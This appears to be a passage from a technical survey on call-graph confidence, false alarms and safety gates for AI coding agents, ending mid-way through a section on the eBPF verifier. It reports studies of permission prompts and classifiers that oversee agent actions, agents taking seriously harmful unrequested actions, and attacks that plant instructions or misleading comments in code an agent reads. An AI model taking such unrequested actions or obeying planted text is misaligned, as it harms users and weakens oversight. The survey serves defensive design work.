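Codebase-Memory reads code with Tree-sitter, a fast parser that covers many languages but does not work out types. Tree-sitter can find the call `second.run()`, but it can't tell which `run` the program will execute. Codebase-Memory therefore tries six ways of matching the name and gives each a fixed confidence:

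| How the tool finds the target | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The file's imports lead to an exact match | 0.95 |
| The file's imports lead to a partial match | 0.85 |
| The same module contains an exact match | 0.90 |
| Only one function in the project has the name | 0.75 |
| Several functions have the name, and the tool takes the nearest | 0.55 |
| The name merely resembles a known one | 0.30–0.40 |

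Vogel and colleagues observed that the first three resolve about 80% of calls in well-structured code. The fifth would probably handle the call at site 2, because several methods are called `run` and the tool's extra type analysis covers only Go, C and C++. The tool would then pick a single target, perhaps the wrong one, and the other exporters would seem to have no caller there.

Other projects label edges with words. Graphify marks each link as EXTRACTED, INFERRED or AMBIGUOUS, so that users can tell which links it found and which it guessed. graphify-rs, a related tool, gives extracted edges a confidence score of 1.0, inferred edges 0.4 to 0.9 and ambiguous edges 0.1 to 0.3, and flags the ambiguous ones for a person to review. CodeGraph's *The Knowledge Graph* describes a scheme without scores, in which CodeGraph marks the edges it guesses at dynamic dispatch as "heuristic" and shows the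 place in the code that led to each guess.

Labels such as "inferred" and "extracted" mean different things in different tools. Ravel labels a match by name "inferred" and leaves unsafe matches unresolved. code-graph (2026) labels a match by name "extracted" and records the matching method in a separate field. A gate that treated "extracted" edges as certain would therefore accept guesses from code-graph that Ravel would label "inferred" or leave unresolved.

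code-graph does have one safeguard that a gate needs. If someone has edited the code since the tool built its graph, it refuses to answer. But the refusal contains a status message, an empty list of edges and a total of zero, so a gate that checked only the total would mistake it for "no callers".

### What the numbers measure

A score is calibrated if it matches the share of edges with that score that are real. For example, about 70 of every 100 edges scored 0.7 should be real. The projects' documentation gives no measured rate for any of these scores. Vogel and colleagues present theirs as fixed settings, and code-graph's README shows a call with a confidence of 0.95 without linking that score to a test.

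Some confidence scores can't be probabilities. Blackwell Systems documents a tool called "knowing", which scores a call 0.7 when it infers the call from syntax alone and 0.9 once a language server, the program that finds definitions for a code editor, has confirmed the target. A call between services that appears once in production records scores only 0.50, and it needs more than 1,000 appearances to reach 0.95. Yet a call that happened once certainly can happen, at least in the version that ran. The score for recorded calls seems to measure how frequent and recent they are, which is little help in deciding whether a deletion is safe. The tool's search for what a change could break follows only the edges from the code, so it leaves out recorded calls.

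A language model assigns Graphify's scores for inferred edges by following written instructions. A change proposed in April 2026 would require the model to pick exactly one value from a fixed list and never use 0.5 (Graphify, 2026). This rule can spread the scores out, but it can't make them match how often the edges are real calls.

Even a well-calibrated score may not show whether a method is safe to delete. A language server would normally resolve the call `second.run()` to the interface method, `Exporter.run`. That result deserves a high score, but it leaves `CsvExporter.run` with no caller. Scores also cover only the edges in the graph, and a deletion can be unsafe because of an edge that is missing. The warnings that Rafieian and colleagues add with CGRizz are more useful for deletions because they show where the tool may have missed a call.

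Calibrating a score is possible but slow. Someone has to sample edges from each confidence level and check them by hand, since a recording can't show that an edge is false. In a study of call-graph pruning that used such a sample, labelling and checking 350 edges took 36 hours. At that rate, checking 200 edges from the 0.7 level would take about 20 hours and would give the share of true edges at that level to within six or seven percentage points. The result might not hold for another language or style of code.

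### Thresholds along a path

Suppose a gate's scores were calibrated, and the graph showed five edges in a row leading from the code that reads a customer list to the code that sends data to an outside server. Each edge has a 0.7 chance of being real. If the chances are independent, the chance that all five are real is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

A gate that ignores paths scoring below 0.5 would drop this one, and even a path of two such edges, which scores 0.49. If the gate applied the same cut-off to each edge instead, it would keep all five edges and therefore the path. Paths made of higher-confidence edges also fall below the cut-off once they are long enough. With edges at 0.9, this happens at the seventh edge.

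Scoring one path at a time also hides how many there are. If ten separate paths of this kind lead to the server, the chance that at least one consists entirely of real edges is

1 − (1 − 0.7⁵)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84.

The gate would still drop all ten. Searching for the single best path does not help, although graphify-rs can find the shortest path weighted by confidence.

Both calculations treat the guesses as independent, which they seldom are, because one assumption can support many edges. If a tool has the wrong class for a variable, every call on that variable gets a wrong target. In the extreme case, all five edges on a path depend on the same assumption, and the chance that the path is real is 0.7 instead of 0.17. Multiplying the scores then makes the path look less likely than it is, and the gate may miss a real danger.

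Treating paths as independent when they are positively correlated causes the opposite error, exaggerating the danger and leading to false alarms. The chance that at least one of the ten paths is real is 84% if they are independent, 66% if they share their first edge but are otherwise independent, and only 17% if either all of them are real or none are.

Alternatives at the same call site are an exception. If a configuration file names exactly one of the three exporters, one of the three edges must be real. But if each exporter is equally likely, treating the edges as independent gives only a 70% chance that at least one is real. A path that needs the file to name `PdfExporter` at one step and `CsvExporter` at another is impossible, even if its edges have high scores.

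A gate can use limits on the probability that every edge on a path is real, and these hold however the edges depend on each other. The probability can be no higher than that of the least likely edge, and no lower than one minus the sum of the edges' probabilities of being false. The range is 0 to 0.7 for five edges at 0.7, and 0.75 to 0.95 for five edges at 0.95. A gate that must not miss any danger should use the upper limit, which means scoring each path by its least likely edge.

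Even then, the score describes the edges, not the whole path. An edge is real if its call happens in some run, but data can travel the path only if all five calls happen in the same run.

Combining several pieces of evidence for the same fact raises the same difficulty. *PRAXIS* (2026), a system that collects knowledge about code for coding agents, merges the confidences of matching notes as 1 − ∏(1 − c), where c is the confidence of each note, so two notes at 0.7 become one at 0.91. The formula is correct if the notes' errors are independent. If a language model drew both notes from the same misleading comment, the score should stay at 0.7 because the second note adds no evidence.

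### Removing edges with machine learning

Some researchers have used scores to prune graphs that have too many edges. The first pruner, cgPruner, computes 11 features for each edge, such as the number of edges that lead to the caller. A model made of many decision trees then scores the edge, and cgPruner removes it if the score is too low. AutoPruner adds features that CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, extracts from the source text of the calling and called methods.

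Early results from pruning call graphs with machine learning looked good. *OriginPruner* (Mir, Keshani and Proksch, 2024) reports that cgPruner cut the share of false edges from 73% to 23% in some cases. *On the Effectiveness of Machine Learning-based Call Graph Pruning* (2024) tested more code models on larger programs and found that pruning raised precision by 25% but lowered recall by 9%. The pruned graphs were about as good as those from a 1-CFA analysis and took less computation.

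Mir and colleagues thought that the recall of cgPruner and AutoPruner was too low for security work. Their alternative removes edges to methods that almost every program overrides, such as `Iterator.next`. This shrank the graphs by 14% to 58% and had little effect on a search for reachable vulnerabilities. But such a graph would be a poor basis for deletions, because a class's own `next` method could lose all its callers.

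The early pruners also had a problem with their training data. Their developers labelled an edge true if it appeared in a recorded run and false otherwise, even though the runs covered only part of each program. In *Is Call Graph Pruning Really Effective?*, Rafieian, Birsan and colleagues (2026) checked these labels in NJR1, the dataset used in all three sets of experiments.

Rafieian and colleagues first removed library calls and indirect links, which left 74,850 edges. The recordings contained 48,374 of these. A more precise analysis eliminated another 779, so they counted those as false. They then sampled 350 of the remaining edges, all of which the pruners' developers had treated as false. They could classify 348 by reading the code, and 313 of those were real.

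The table shows how the corrected labels changed the results. Coverage is the share of the known real edges that the graph contains.

| Labels | Graph | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded edges count as false | original | 54% | 71% |
| Unrecorded edges count as false | after cgPruner | 67% | 61% |
| Unrecorded edges count as false | after AutoPruner | 64% | 63% |
| Checked edges only | original | 97% | 71% |
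| Checked edges only | after cgPruner | 96% | 71% |
| Checked edges only | after AutoPruner | 98% | 71% |

The original graph had almost no false edges to prune. The 97% precision figure excludes about 25,000 unchecked edges, but if 90% of them are real, as in the sample, precision is still about 95%. The earlier gains came largely from removing real edges that the recordings had missed.

Pruning might still help on programs that produce more false edges. Rafieian and colleagues therefore used the four Java programs that Helm and colleagues had recorded. They collected 41,952 labels from the recordings, from comparisons between analyses and from 748 edges they judged by hand. They tried five models on seven kinds of call graph.

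A CodeBERT pruner achieved the largest gain in precision, from 80% to 89% on a graph from WALA, but coverage fell from 84% to 72%. For every 100 known real edges, the original graph had 84 real edges and about 21 false ones, and the pruned graph had 72 and about nine, so the pruner removed roughly one real edge for each false one. On the hand-labelled edges, precision rose by five points and coverage fell by 11.

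One reason is that the models' input covers too little of the program. The class of an object often depends on code outside both the caller and the callee. At site 2, it depends on the configuration file, and a model can't learn what that file contains from the text of `main` and `CsvExporter.run`. Structural features such as the number of targets at a call site don't help either, because they are the same for all three exporters.

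Agreement between models can be weak evidence that an edge is real, because the models can make the same mistakes. In one test, the decision-tree model kept about 70% of the false edges that CodeBERT kept. CodeBERT also tended to be highly confident about its false edges.

The two models agreed much less on the real edges they wrongly removed, with only about a tenth in common. Removing an edge only when both models rejected it would have lost about a tenth as many real edges as using either model alone, but kept about 30% more false ones. That rule suits a deletion gate better, though it still removes real edges without evidence that the calls can't happen.

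### Language models as call-graph builders

A language model can also list a program's calls by reading the code. *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (2025) found that models tended to list nonexistent direct calls for Java programs and to miss real ones in C and C++.

*An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test called TraceEval. The researchers took Python, JavaScript and Java source files from more than 1,600 repositories and had GPT-5.4 write code to run each file. They recorded the calls made during each run, then asked ten language models to list those calls from the source. The test set has 2,129 programs, most of them short, with about three calls each. The table shows five of the models, and one of them again after extra training. F1 combines precision and recall into one score.

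| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.8% | 81.9% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.8% | 71.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | 78.4% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 41.9% | 52.8% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.5% | 23.1% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, after training on recorded calls | 80.7% | 63.6% | 71.2% |

Even the best model missed almost a fifth of the recorded calls in programs of a few dozen lines, so its failure to find a caller is not enough evidence for a gate to approve a deletion. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. But the test was easier than real use in one respect, because the questions named the functions that had made calls and the models only had to find the targets.

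Precision is harder to interpret because the recording covers one run with fixed input. In one program, a function calls `inherit` only if its arguments have the wrong types, and the test never passes such arguments. Claude Opus 4.6 listed the call, which counted as an error. In the original library, other arguments are possible, so the edge may well be real.

Another of its errors would matter more to a gate. A Java program called `close` on a `ZipRODirectory` object through a variable declared as the interface `Directory`, and the model listed the interface's method instead of the one that ran. The same error at site 2 would list `Exporter.run` and leave `CsvExporter.run` without a caller.

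The trained Qwen model has almost the same F1 as Claude Opus 4.6, but it lists fewer false calls and misses twice as many real ones. Its training examples came from single runs, so it may have learned to leave out calls on branches that those runs did not take, much as the pruners did. A gate's designer should therefore compare models on recall and precision separately.

Models can be more useful when other evidence limits their choices. FACET, Kaixuan Li and colleagues' tool for C function pointers, uses rules to restrict which targets its language model can choose and to check the model's decisions. An earlier tool, SEA, lets a model decide without such limits. For the nginx call that reached 25 functions, SEA listed those 25 and 17 others, a slightly worse result than simple type matching gave.

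### What an uncertain edge can justify

An inferred edge can always help a reader decide what to look at first. *Call Me Maybe* (2025) describes Graphia, a neural network that ranks the possible targets of JavaScript calls, including calls that static analysis could not resolve. If the ranking is wrong, the reader loses some time. Bug hunters can accept the same risk because they check each result before acting on it. Bug hunters using FACET's refined graph found 17 bugs in C programs, including three that had been in the Linux kernel's ext4 file system for at least 14 years.

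An inferred edge can also trigger another check. If a graph has a doubtful edge from site 2 to `CsvExporter.run`, the gate can read the configuration file or run the program and record the call. Ravel's instructions likewise tell agents to read the code and its tests before editing anything found through the graph.

An inferred edge can also justify the stronger response of withholding automatic approval. When the edge is used only to block a deletion, a badly calibrated score can cause nothing worse than a false alarm. How many weak edges should block approval depends on how disruptive those alarms are. Approving the deletion requires evidence that the call can't happen, and neither a low score on the edge nor its removal by a pruner is enough.

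Guards need the opposite treatment. An inferred call to `policy.check()` must not count as protection, however high its confidence score, because the system could then allow an unsafe action based on a wrong guess or a misleading comment planted by an attacker.

No confidence score is high enough to justify punishing a developer. Even if every edge on the path is certain, the rule that closes a developer's account must still require a record that the code sent the secret.

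## Alarm fatigue: keeping false alarms low enough for people to act

A gate that blocks a deletion because of a doubtful edge risks only a false alarm, but repeated false alarms can cause alarm fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many that needed no action. Suppose a gate uses a CHA graph, which has an edge to every exporter, and sends each blocked deletion to a developer. If the developer has already overruled the gate for twenty dead classes like `XmlExporter`, `CsvExporter` will look like another dead class, even if it is still in use.

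### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful actions and also flags 2% of the harmless ones. On average it raises 9.5 real alarms and about 200 false ones, so only 4.5% of its alarms are real.

In general, if a share π of actions is harmful, the detector's recall is r and its false-positive rate is f, then

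precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The table keeps recall at 95% and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | All alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 209 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 19 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 10.5 | 90% |

Better recall hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. If the detector caught all ten harmful actions at a false-positive rate of 2%, only 4.8% of alarms would be real, because nearly all the alarms come from the 9,990 harmless actions. At ten minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need 35 hours for the alarms in the first row and just over three hours for those in the second.

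Precision also depends on how common harmful actions are. If half the actions were harmful, the same detector with a 2% false positive rate would be right in 98% of its alarms. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases can make a detector look far more precise than it will be in use.

In the formula, "false-positive rate" means the share of harmless actions that raise an alarm, but software companies often use the term for the share of alarms that are false. The detector in the first row has a rate of 2% by the first definition and 95.5% by the second.

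### What developers do with warnings

Programmers ignored static-analysis warnings long before AI agents existed. Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). Sixteen were professionals at a large company, and four were graduate students with industry experience. In sessions of 40 to 60 minutes, the developers described how they had used such tools and suggested improvements, and most also ran a tool while thinking aloud.

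All 20 people in the sample considered the tools useful. But 14 complained about the output, including the false positives and the number of warnings, and 19 said the warnings did not explain enough about what was wrong or what to do instead. Some thought they could tolerate many false positives if the tools presented them better. The sample was small and included only people who had used such tools, so the results are more reliable for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are.

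Coverity, a company that began selling a bug finder in 2002, saw similar problems on a larger scale. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) reports that problems arise easily when more than 30% of a tool's reports are false. People start ignoring the tool and labeling complicated true bugs as false, which lowers their trust further. The company aimed to keep false reports below 20% in its established checks. The first reports mattered most, and if about three in a row were false, people tended to dismiss the whole tool.

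Some of those "false" reports were correct. One programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one element past the end of an array. For many years Coverity gave up on checks for concurrency errors because the errors were harder to explain to users than to find. Coverity's thresholds come from its experience with about 700 customers, not from an experiment.

Google set a stricter limit after several failures. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes three attempts to make the Java tool FindBugs part of its programmers' work:

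- In 2006, a nightly scan sent its results to a dashboard, which few engineers visited.
- In a company-wide effort in May 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746 of them, but fixed only 640.
- Google then showed the warnings during code review, but dropped this in 2011, partly because unhelpful warnings had cost the tool its credibility.

Google now counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it, so a correct warning that the developer misunderstands counts against the tool, but a mistaken one that leads to a useful clean-up does not. Checks shown in code review must keep their effective false positives below 10%, a figure that Google first chose somewhat arbitrarily. Checks that stop code from compiling must produce none.

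Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning, and Google disables an analyser if the ratio of complaints goes above 10%. In early 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. One check drew roughly one complaint a week even though it was always right. The complaints stopped when its developers reworded the message.

To meet the 10% limit in the example with 10,000 actions, the detector could raise only one false alarm for roughly every 9,500 harmless actions. That may be hard for a gate that relies on a call graph, because the analyses that Google used widely were simple and did not follow calls through the whole program. Google's measure is also risky for safety checks. If people do not understand a check's warnings about a rare but serious danger, their complaints could lead to the check being switched off, so someone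 should first review a sample of the rejected warnings.

### When the warning arrives

When a warning appears can matter as much as its accuracy. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) reports that the company first ran its analyser Infer on all of its Android code every night. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the issues to developers, who fixed almost none of them, although the team thought that fewer than 20% were false. The team then had Infer comment on code changes during review, and developers fixed more than 70% of the issues, even though the analysis and its share of false alarms were the same.

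Facebook's developers said that nightly reports made them stop their current task and recall other code, and often reached someone who had never worked on that code. Comments during review, by contrast, concerned a change that the author was already discussing.

This was not a controlled experiment, and the timing was not all that changed. The nightly run covered old code, while the review comments mostly covered new problems. In a survey, Google's developers considered 74% of the issues flagged during compilation to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in checked-in code. Testing and review have usually caught the serious errors by the time code is checked in. Some of Facebook's improvement may therefore have come from showing developers more important problems.

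A gate for AI agents has the advantage of raising its alarm just before the agent acts. But the person who responds may not have written either the agent's change or the class it is about to delete, so they may lack the context that helped Facebook's developers.

For security problems, Facebook accepted more false alarms. Its analyser Zoncolan sends some reports to a small group of security engineers. People acted on more than 80% of its reports, and it detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs. A gate could also send its less certain alarms to specialists, if there are few enough for them to read.

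Better timing did not solve the problem of volume. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) reports that an engineer could easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, and that less important signals could drown out a very important one.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Coding agents have created a new source of fatigue, the permission prompt. Anthropic's Claude Code can prompt its user to approve individual actions, such as shell commands. Unlike an analysis warning, such a prompt does not indicate that anything is wrong. A system that prompts for every action is like a detector with a false-positive rate of 100%, and in the example above only one prompt in 1,000 would concern a harmful action.

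Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone does not show that people are careless. To test whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

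Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind "auto mode", which judges an agent's actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The published totals give the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have blocked 943 of the dangerous commands, only six more than the 937 that the classifier blocked alone.

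Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's blocking rate did not change with session length. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly might have reached 50 prompts more often, which would explain part of the difference.

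The testers may have been less careful than usual because they had no code of their own to lose, though knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and used the results to justify making auto mode the default on several plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

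The experiment measured how many dangerous commands the classifier blocked, but not how many harmless ones, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but that figure does not separate false alarms from correct blocks.

In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

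The 13.6% figure does not measure the share of real dangers that people would catch among analysis warnings. A warning that site 2 might load `CsvExporter` gives the reader something specific to check, which a routine prompt does not. Anthropic's users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. They may often have done so because they preferred another approach, but they were evidently not approving everything by reflex.

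Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn off the check. By June 2026, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks.

### Language models that filter alarms

Another way to protect people's attention is to have a language model filter out false alarms before anyone reads them, but it may also filter out real ones.

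The need to keep false alarms low has persisted since the studies at Google and Facebook. For *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 alarms from the advertising division of the Chinese company Tencent, and 328 were false. Including the alarms they left out because of missing code or similar problems, more than 90% were false. Developers spent about ten minutes on each alarm, and a second reviewer then spent about as long on each one the developers judged false.

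Asking a model for a verdict with a basic prompt worked poorly. Claude Opus 4 removed 26% of the false alarms and wrongly dismissed 17% of the real bugs. The best method, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to find the conditions under which a program could reach the reported error, then uses a model to assess whether they can all hold at once. With Claude Opus 4, it removed 94% of the false alarms and dismissed 12% of the real bugs. Using GPT-4o instead raised those figures to 98% and 25%.

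Tencent expects a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs, and even the better result falls short of that. Du and colleagues suggest that such a method could replace one round of human review but not all of it. For the people who still checked alarms, the models' explanations cut the average time from about ten minutes to three minutes.

Some filters let an agent explore the code. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested three agent programs with three models. On a benchmark of small Java programs, at least one of four analysis tools had flagged 98.3% of the harmless cases, and the best agent reduced this to 6.3%. That figure counts only false alarms, so it does not show how many real vulnerabilities the agent dismissed.

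Their tests on real projects do show this. One used 50 alerts from Java projects, 19 of them real, and another used 50 from C and C++ projects, 28 of them real. The table gives some of these results alongside those from Tencent and two other studies. A few agent runs left some alerts without a result, so the percentages exclude those alerts.

| Filter | Alarms from | False alarms removed | Real bugs wrongly dismissed |
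|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 | Tencent | 94% | 12% |
| LLM4PFA, GPT-4o | Tencent | 98% | 25% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | Java projects | 93% | 67% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek Chat | Java projects | 39% | 0% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | Java projects | 64% | 26% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | C and C++ projects | 95% | 4% |
| VulnSAGE | four C/C++ collections | 92% | at most 6% |
| EVIDENT, GPT-5.5 | 200 labelled alarms | 64% | 0% |

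GPT-5 with the agent program OpenHands removed nearly all the false alarms, but it did so by dismissing most alarms, including two thirds of the real vulnerabilities. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly dismissed 26% of the real vulnerabilities in one sample and 4% in the other, the C and C++ sample, so a good result on one set of programs may not carry over to another. The samples are also small. The 4% is a single vulnerability, and the two people who labelled the alerts in that sample initially disagreed about seven.

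The last two filters in the table do not rely on the model's verdict alone. VulnSAGE (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to cite the program facts its judgement depends on. Suppose a tool warns that a program may read part of an object before setting it, and the model classifies the warning as false on the grounds that a helper function sets that part first. Program analysis then checks whether the helper really receives that object and sets that part of it. If a cited fact is wrong, VulnSAGE disregards the model's argument. VulnSAGE removed 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 real defects. It rejected the other five or left them undecided.

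Without the checks, VulnSAGE classified 14 false alarms as real on one collection, up from four, and missed three real defects on another, up from one.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) presents EVIDENT, in which a language model writes a harness, a small program that sets up the suspicious code so that the static analyser Eva can check it. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT removed 102 of 160 false alarms and kept all 40 confirmed bugs. Three weaker models also kept every bug but left more alarms unresolved. Dismissing none of 40 bugs is still compatible with a true dismissal rate of up to about 7%.

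A filter also needs a rule for when it fails. *QASecClaw* (2026) keeps every alarm in a batch if the call to the model fails, times out or returns a malformed answer. A gate with this rule would treat a filter failure as an alarm rather than as permission to proceed.

In the example with 10,000 actions, a filter that matched LLM4PFA's results for Claude Opus 4 would reduce the 209 alarms to about 20, of which 41% would be real. But the number of harmful actions that raise no alarm would grow from 0.5 to 1.6 out of ten.

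Suppose reviewers of the unfiltered alarms stopped only 13.6% of the harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did. They would stop 1.3 of the ten. With the filter, they would stop as many if they caught 15.5% of the harmful actions that still reached them, so a small improvement in attention would make up for the harmful actions the filter dismissed. But if the gate blocks every alarm automatically, there is no reviewer attention to save, and the filter reduces false alarms only by letting more harmful actions through.

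### Whether to start from an alarm list

OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn't Include a SAST Report* (2026) explains that the company chose to have its security agent, Codex Security, start from the code and what it is meant to do rather than from a list of alarms to filter. (SAST, or static application security testing, is static analysis that looks for security flaws.) The agent tries to confirm a suspected vulnerability before reporting it to a person, where possible by running code in an isolated environment.

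The main argument is that many of the hardest vulnerabilities depend on whether the checks applied to data work, rather than on whether the data reaches a dangerous place. Suppose a web application compares an address with a list of permitted patterns, decodes any encoded characters in it and then sends the user there. Static analysis can show that the check runs, but usually can't show that it still restricts the address after decoding. Express, the JavaScript web library, had a vulnerability of this kind in 2024.

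OpenAI gives three further reasons for not starting from a static-analysis report:

1. The agent might spend too much effort on the places where the tool has already looked, and miss other kinds of problem.
2. The report contains assumptions, for example about which checks make data safe, and the agent might merely confirm or dismiss them instead of investigating.
3. It becomes harder to measure what the agent can find by itself.

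A long list of alerts can still lead to real defects, even when most of the alerts lead to no reproduced defect. Chen and colleagues started with 45,440 alerts that five tools had raised on 200 popular C and C++ projects. From these, the VulnSAGE system reproduced 104 defects by running the programs. Maintainers had responded to 26 of the 104 and confirmed 24, including ten that were previously unknown.

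OpenAI grants that static analysis is good at enforcing coding standards and finding known patterns across large amounts of code. It also grants that existing findings can help with narrow, well-understood kinds of bug. Its post gives no figures comparing the agent's results with and without a report. The third reason matters mostly to a company measuring its own product. A user could address the first by running the agent and the static analysis separately and combining their findings.

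A deletion gate has a narrower task than a search for vulnerabilities because it only has to check the class the agent wants to remove. Starting from a call graph makes sense there, but OpenAI's second reason still applies. An agent that receives a report of "no callers" for `CsvExporter` may just look for confirmation, and it will find some, because no other code mentions the class. The gate's designer could instead give the agent the list of unresolved calls and ask it to find a way for the program to load `CsvExporter`, which would lead it to site 2 and the configuration file.

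## Systems that act on static analysis without human review

Four established kinds of system use static analysis to decide, without human review, whether to load a program, skip a test, delete code or dismiss a security warning. When the analysis is inconclusive, program loaders refuse the program, but the other systems usually still skip the test, delete the code or dismiss the warning.

### The eBPF verifier

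eBPF lets users run small programs of their own inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Companies use it for networking, monitoring and security. A mistake inside the kernel can crash or expose the whole machine, so a static analyser called the eBPF verifier checks each program as it loads. The verifier must establish that the program uses memory safely and always finishes, or the kernel refuses to load it. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier of the Linux Kernel*, put the number of devices that run the verifier in the billions.

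The Linux eBPF verifier uses abstract interpretation, the method behind Astrée. It follows each path through the program and describes what every register (a slot that holds one value) might contain. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) lists five parts in each description. Four are intervals, which give the register's lowest and highest possible values when it is read as a signed or unsigned number of 64 or 32 bits. The fifth is a tristate number, which marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown (x).

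The verifier uses each part to narrow the others. The tristate number 01x0 can be 4 or 6, so if the interval runs from 2 to 6, the verifier can narrow it to 4 to 6. The verifier also narrows intervals at branches. If a register holds a value from 5 to 15 and the program jumps when the value exceeds 10, the verifier continues with 11 to 15 on the path that jumps and 5 to 10 on the other.

### Why the verifier rejects safe programs

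These descriptions cover one register at a time, so they lose connections between registers. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position *u* and can take up at most the remaining 800 − *u* bytes, so it can never go past byte 800. The verifier stores the start and the length as two separate intervals and adds them:

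[0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600].

Since 1600 is past the end of the buffer, the verifier rejects the program.

Some rejections come from imprecise arithmetic. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) describes a program that multiplies a value of 1 or 3 by 3, so the result is 3 or 9. The verifier's old rule for tristate numbers gave xxx1, which allows all eight odd numbers up to 15. A new rule gives x0x1, which allows only four and lets the verifier prove that the program never takes a branch that would break the rules.

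The verifier can also reject a program because of code that never runs. Suppose a register's interval is 7 to 9 on some path, and its tristate number is x10x, which stands for 4, 5, 12 and 13. No number fits both, so the program can't take this path. The verifier missed this because it compared only the outer limits of the two descriptions, and 7 to 9 lies inside 4 to 13. It also had no way to represent "no possible value", so it continued along the path and could reject the program for an unsafe operation there.

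Vishwanathan and colleagues trace more than three years of bug reports to such contradictions. In one incident, the verifier rejected valid programs from Cilium, a networking system, after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster of machines lost its connections. A verifier that rejects programs when unsure can therefore cause harm, because other systems may need those programs.

Earlier proofs of the verifier's soundness did not reveal the problem because they covered only values that can occur, and no value can occur on a dead path. Vishwanathan and colleagues find the contradictions by computing the next number that fits a tristate number. In the example, 7 does not fit x10x and the next number that does is 12, which is above 9, so no number fits both descriptions. The calculation takes the same short time however many numbers the description allows.

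With this check, the verifier accepted five safe test programs that it had previously rejected. On 5,563 existing test cases, it gave the same verdicts as before, including 1,514 correct rejections, and took 1.48% longer on average. Linux has merged the function that finds the next fitting number.

### How developers get a rejected program accepted

When the eBPF verifier rejects a program, the program usually has a bug. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections, and in 191 of them the developer had to correct the program. In the other 44 (19%), the source code was correct. The remedy was a change to the compiler in 18 of these cases, to the system's setup in 14 and to the verifier in 12. The rejections were drawn from requests for help, bug reports, fixes and the kernel's own tests, so the 19%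 does not measure how often ordinary developers encounter a wrong rejection.

The verifier's messages make both kinds of rejection hard to fix. They show the instruction where the check failed, but the cause is often earlier in the program, and one message covered nine different causes. Zheng and colleagues built a tool that finds where the program lost the property the verifier needed. With the tool's explanation, the language model Qwen3.6 27B repaired 38 of 75 rejected programs on the first attempt, compared with 22 with only the verifier's log.

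Another approach lets the developer's machine supply a proof. Sun (2025), in *bpf*, a proposed set of changes to the kernel, describes how this works. When the verifier can't establish a safety condition C on a path with conditions P, it writes down the formula

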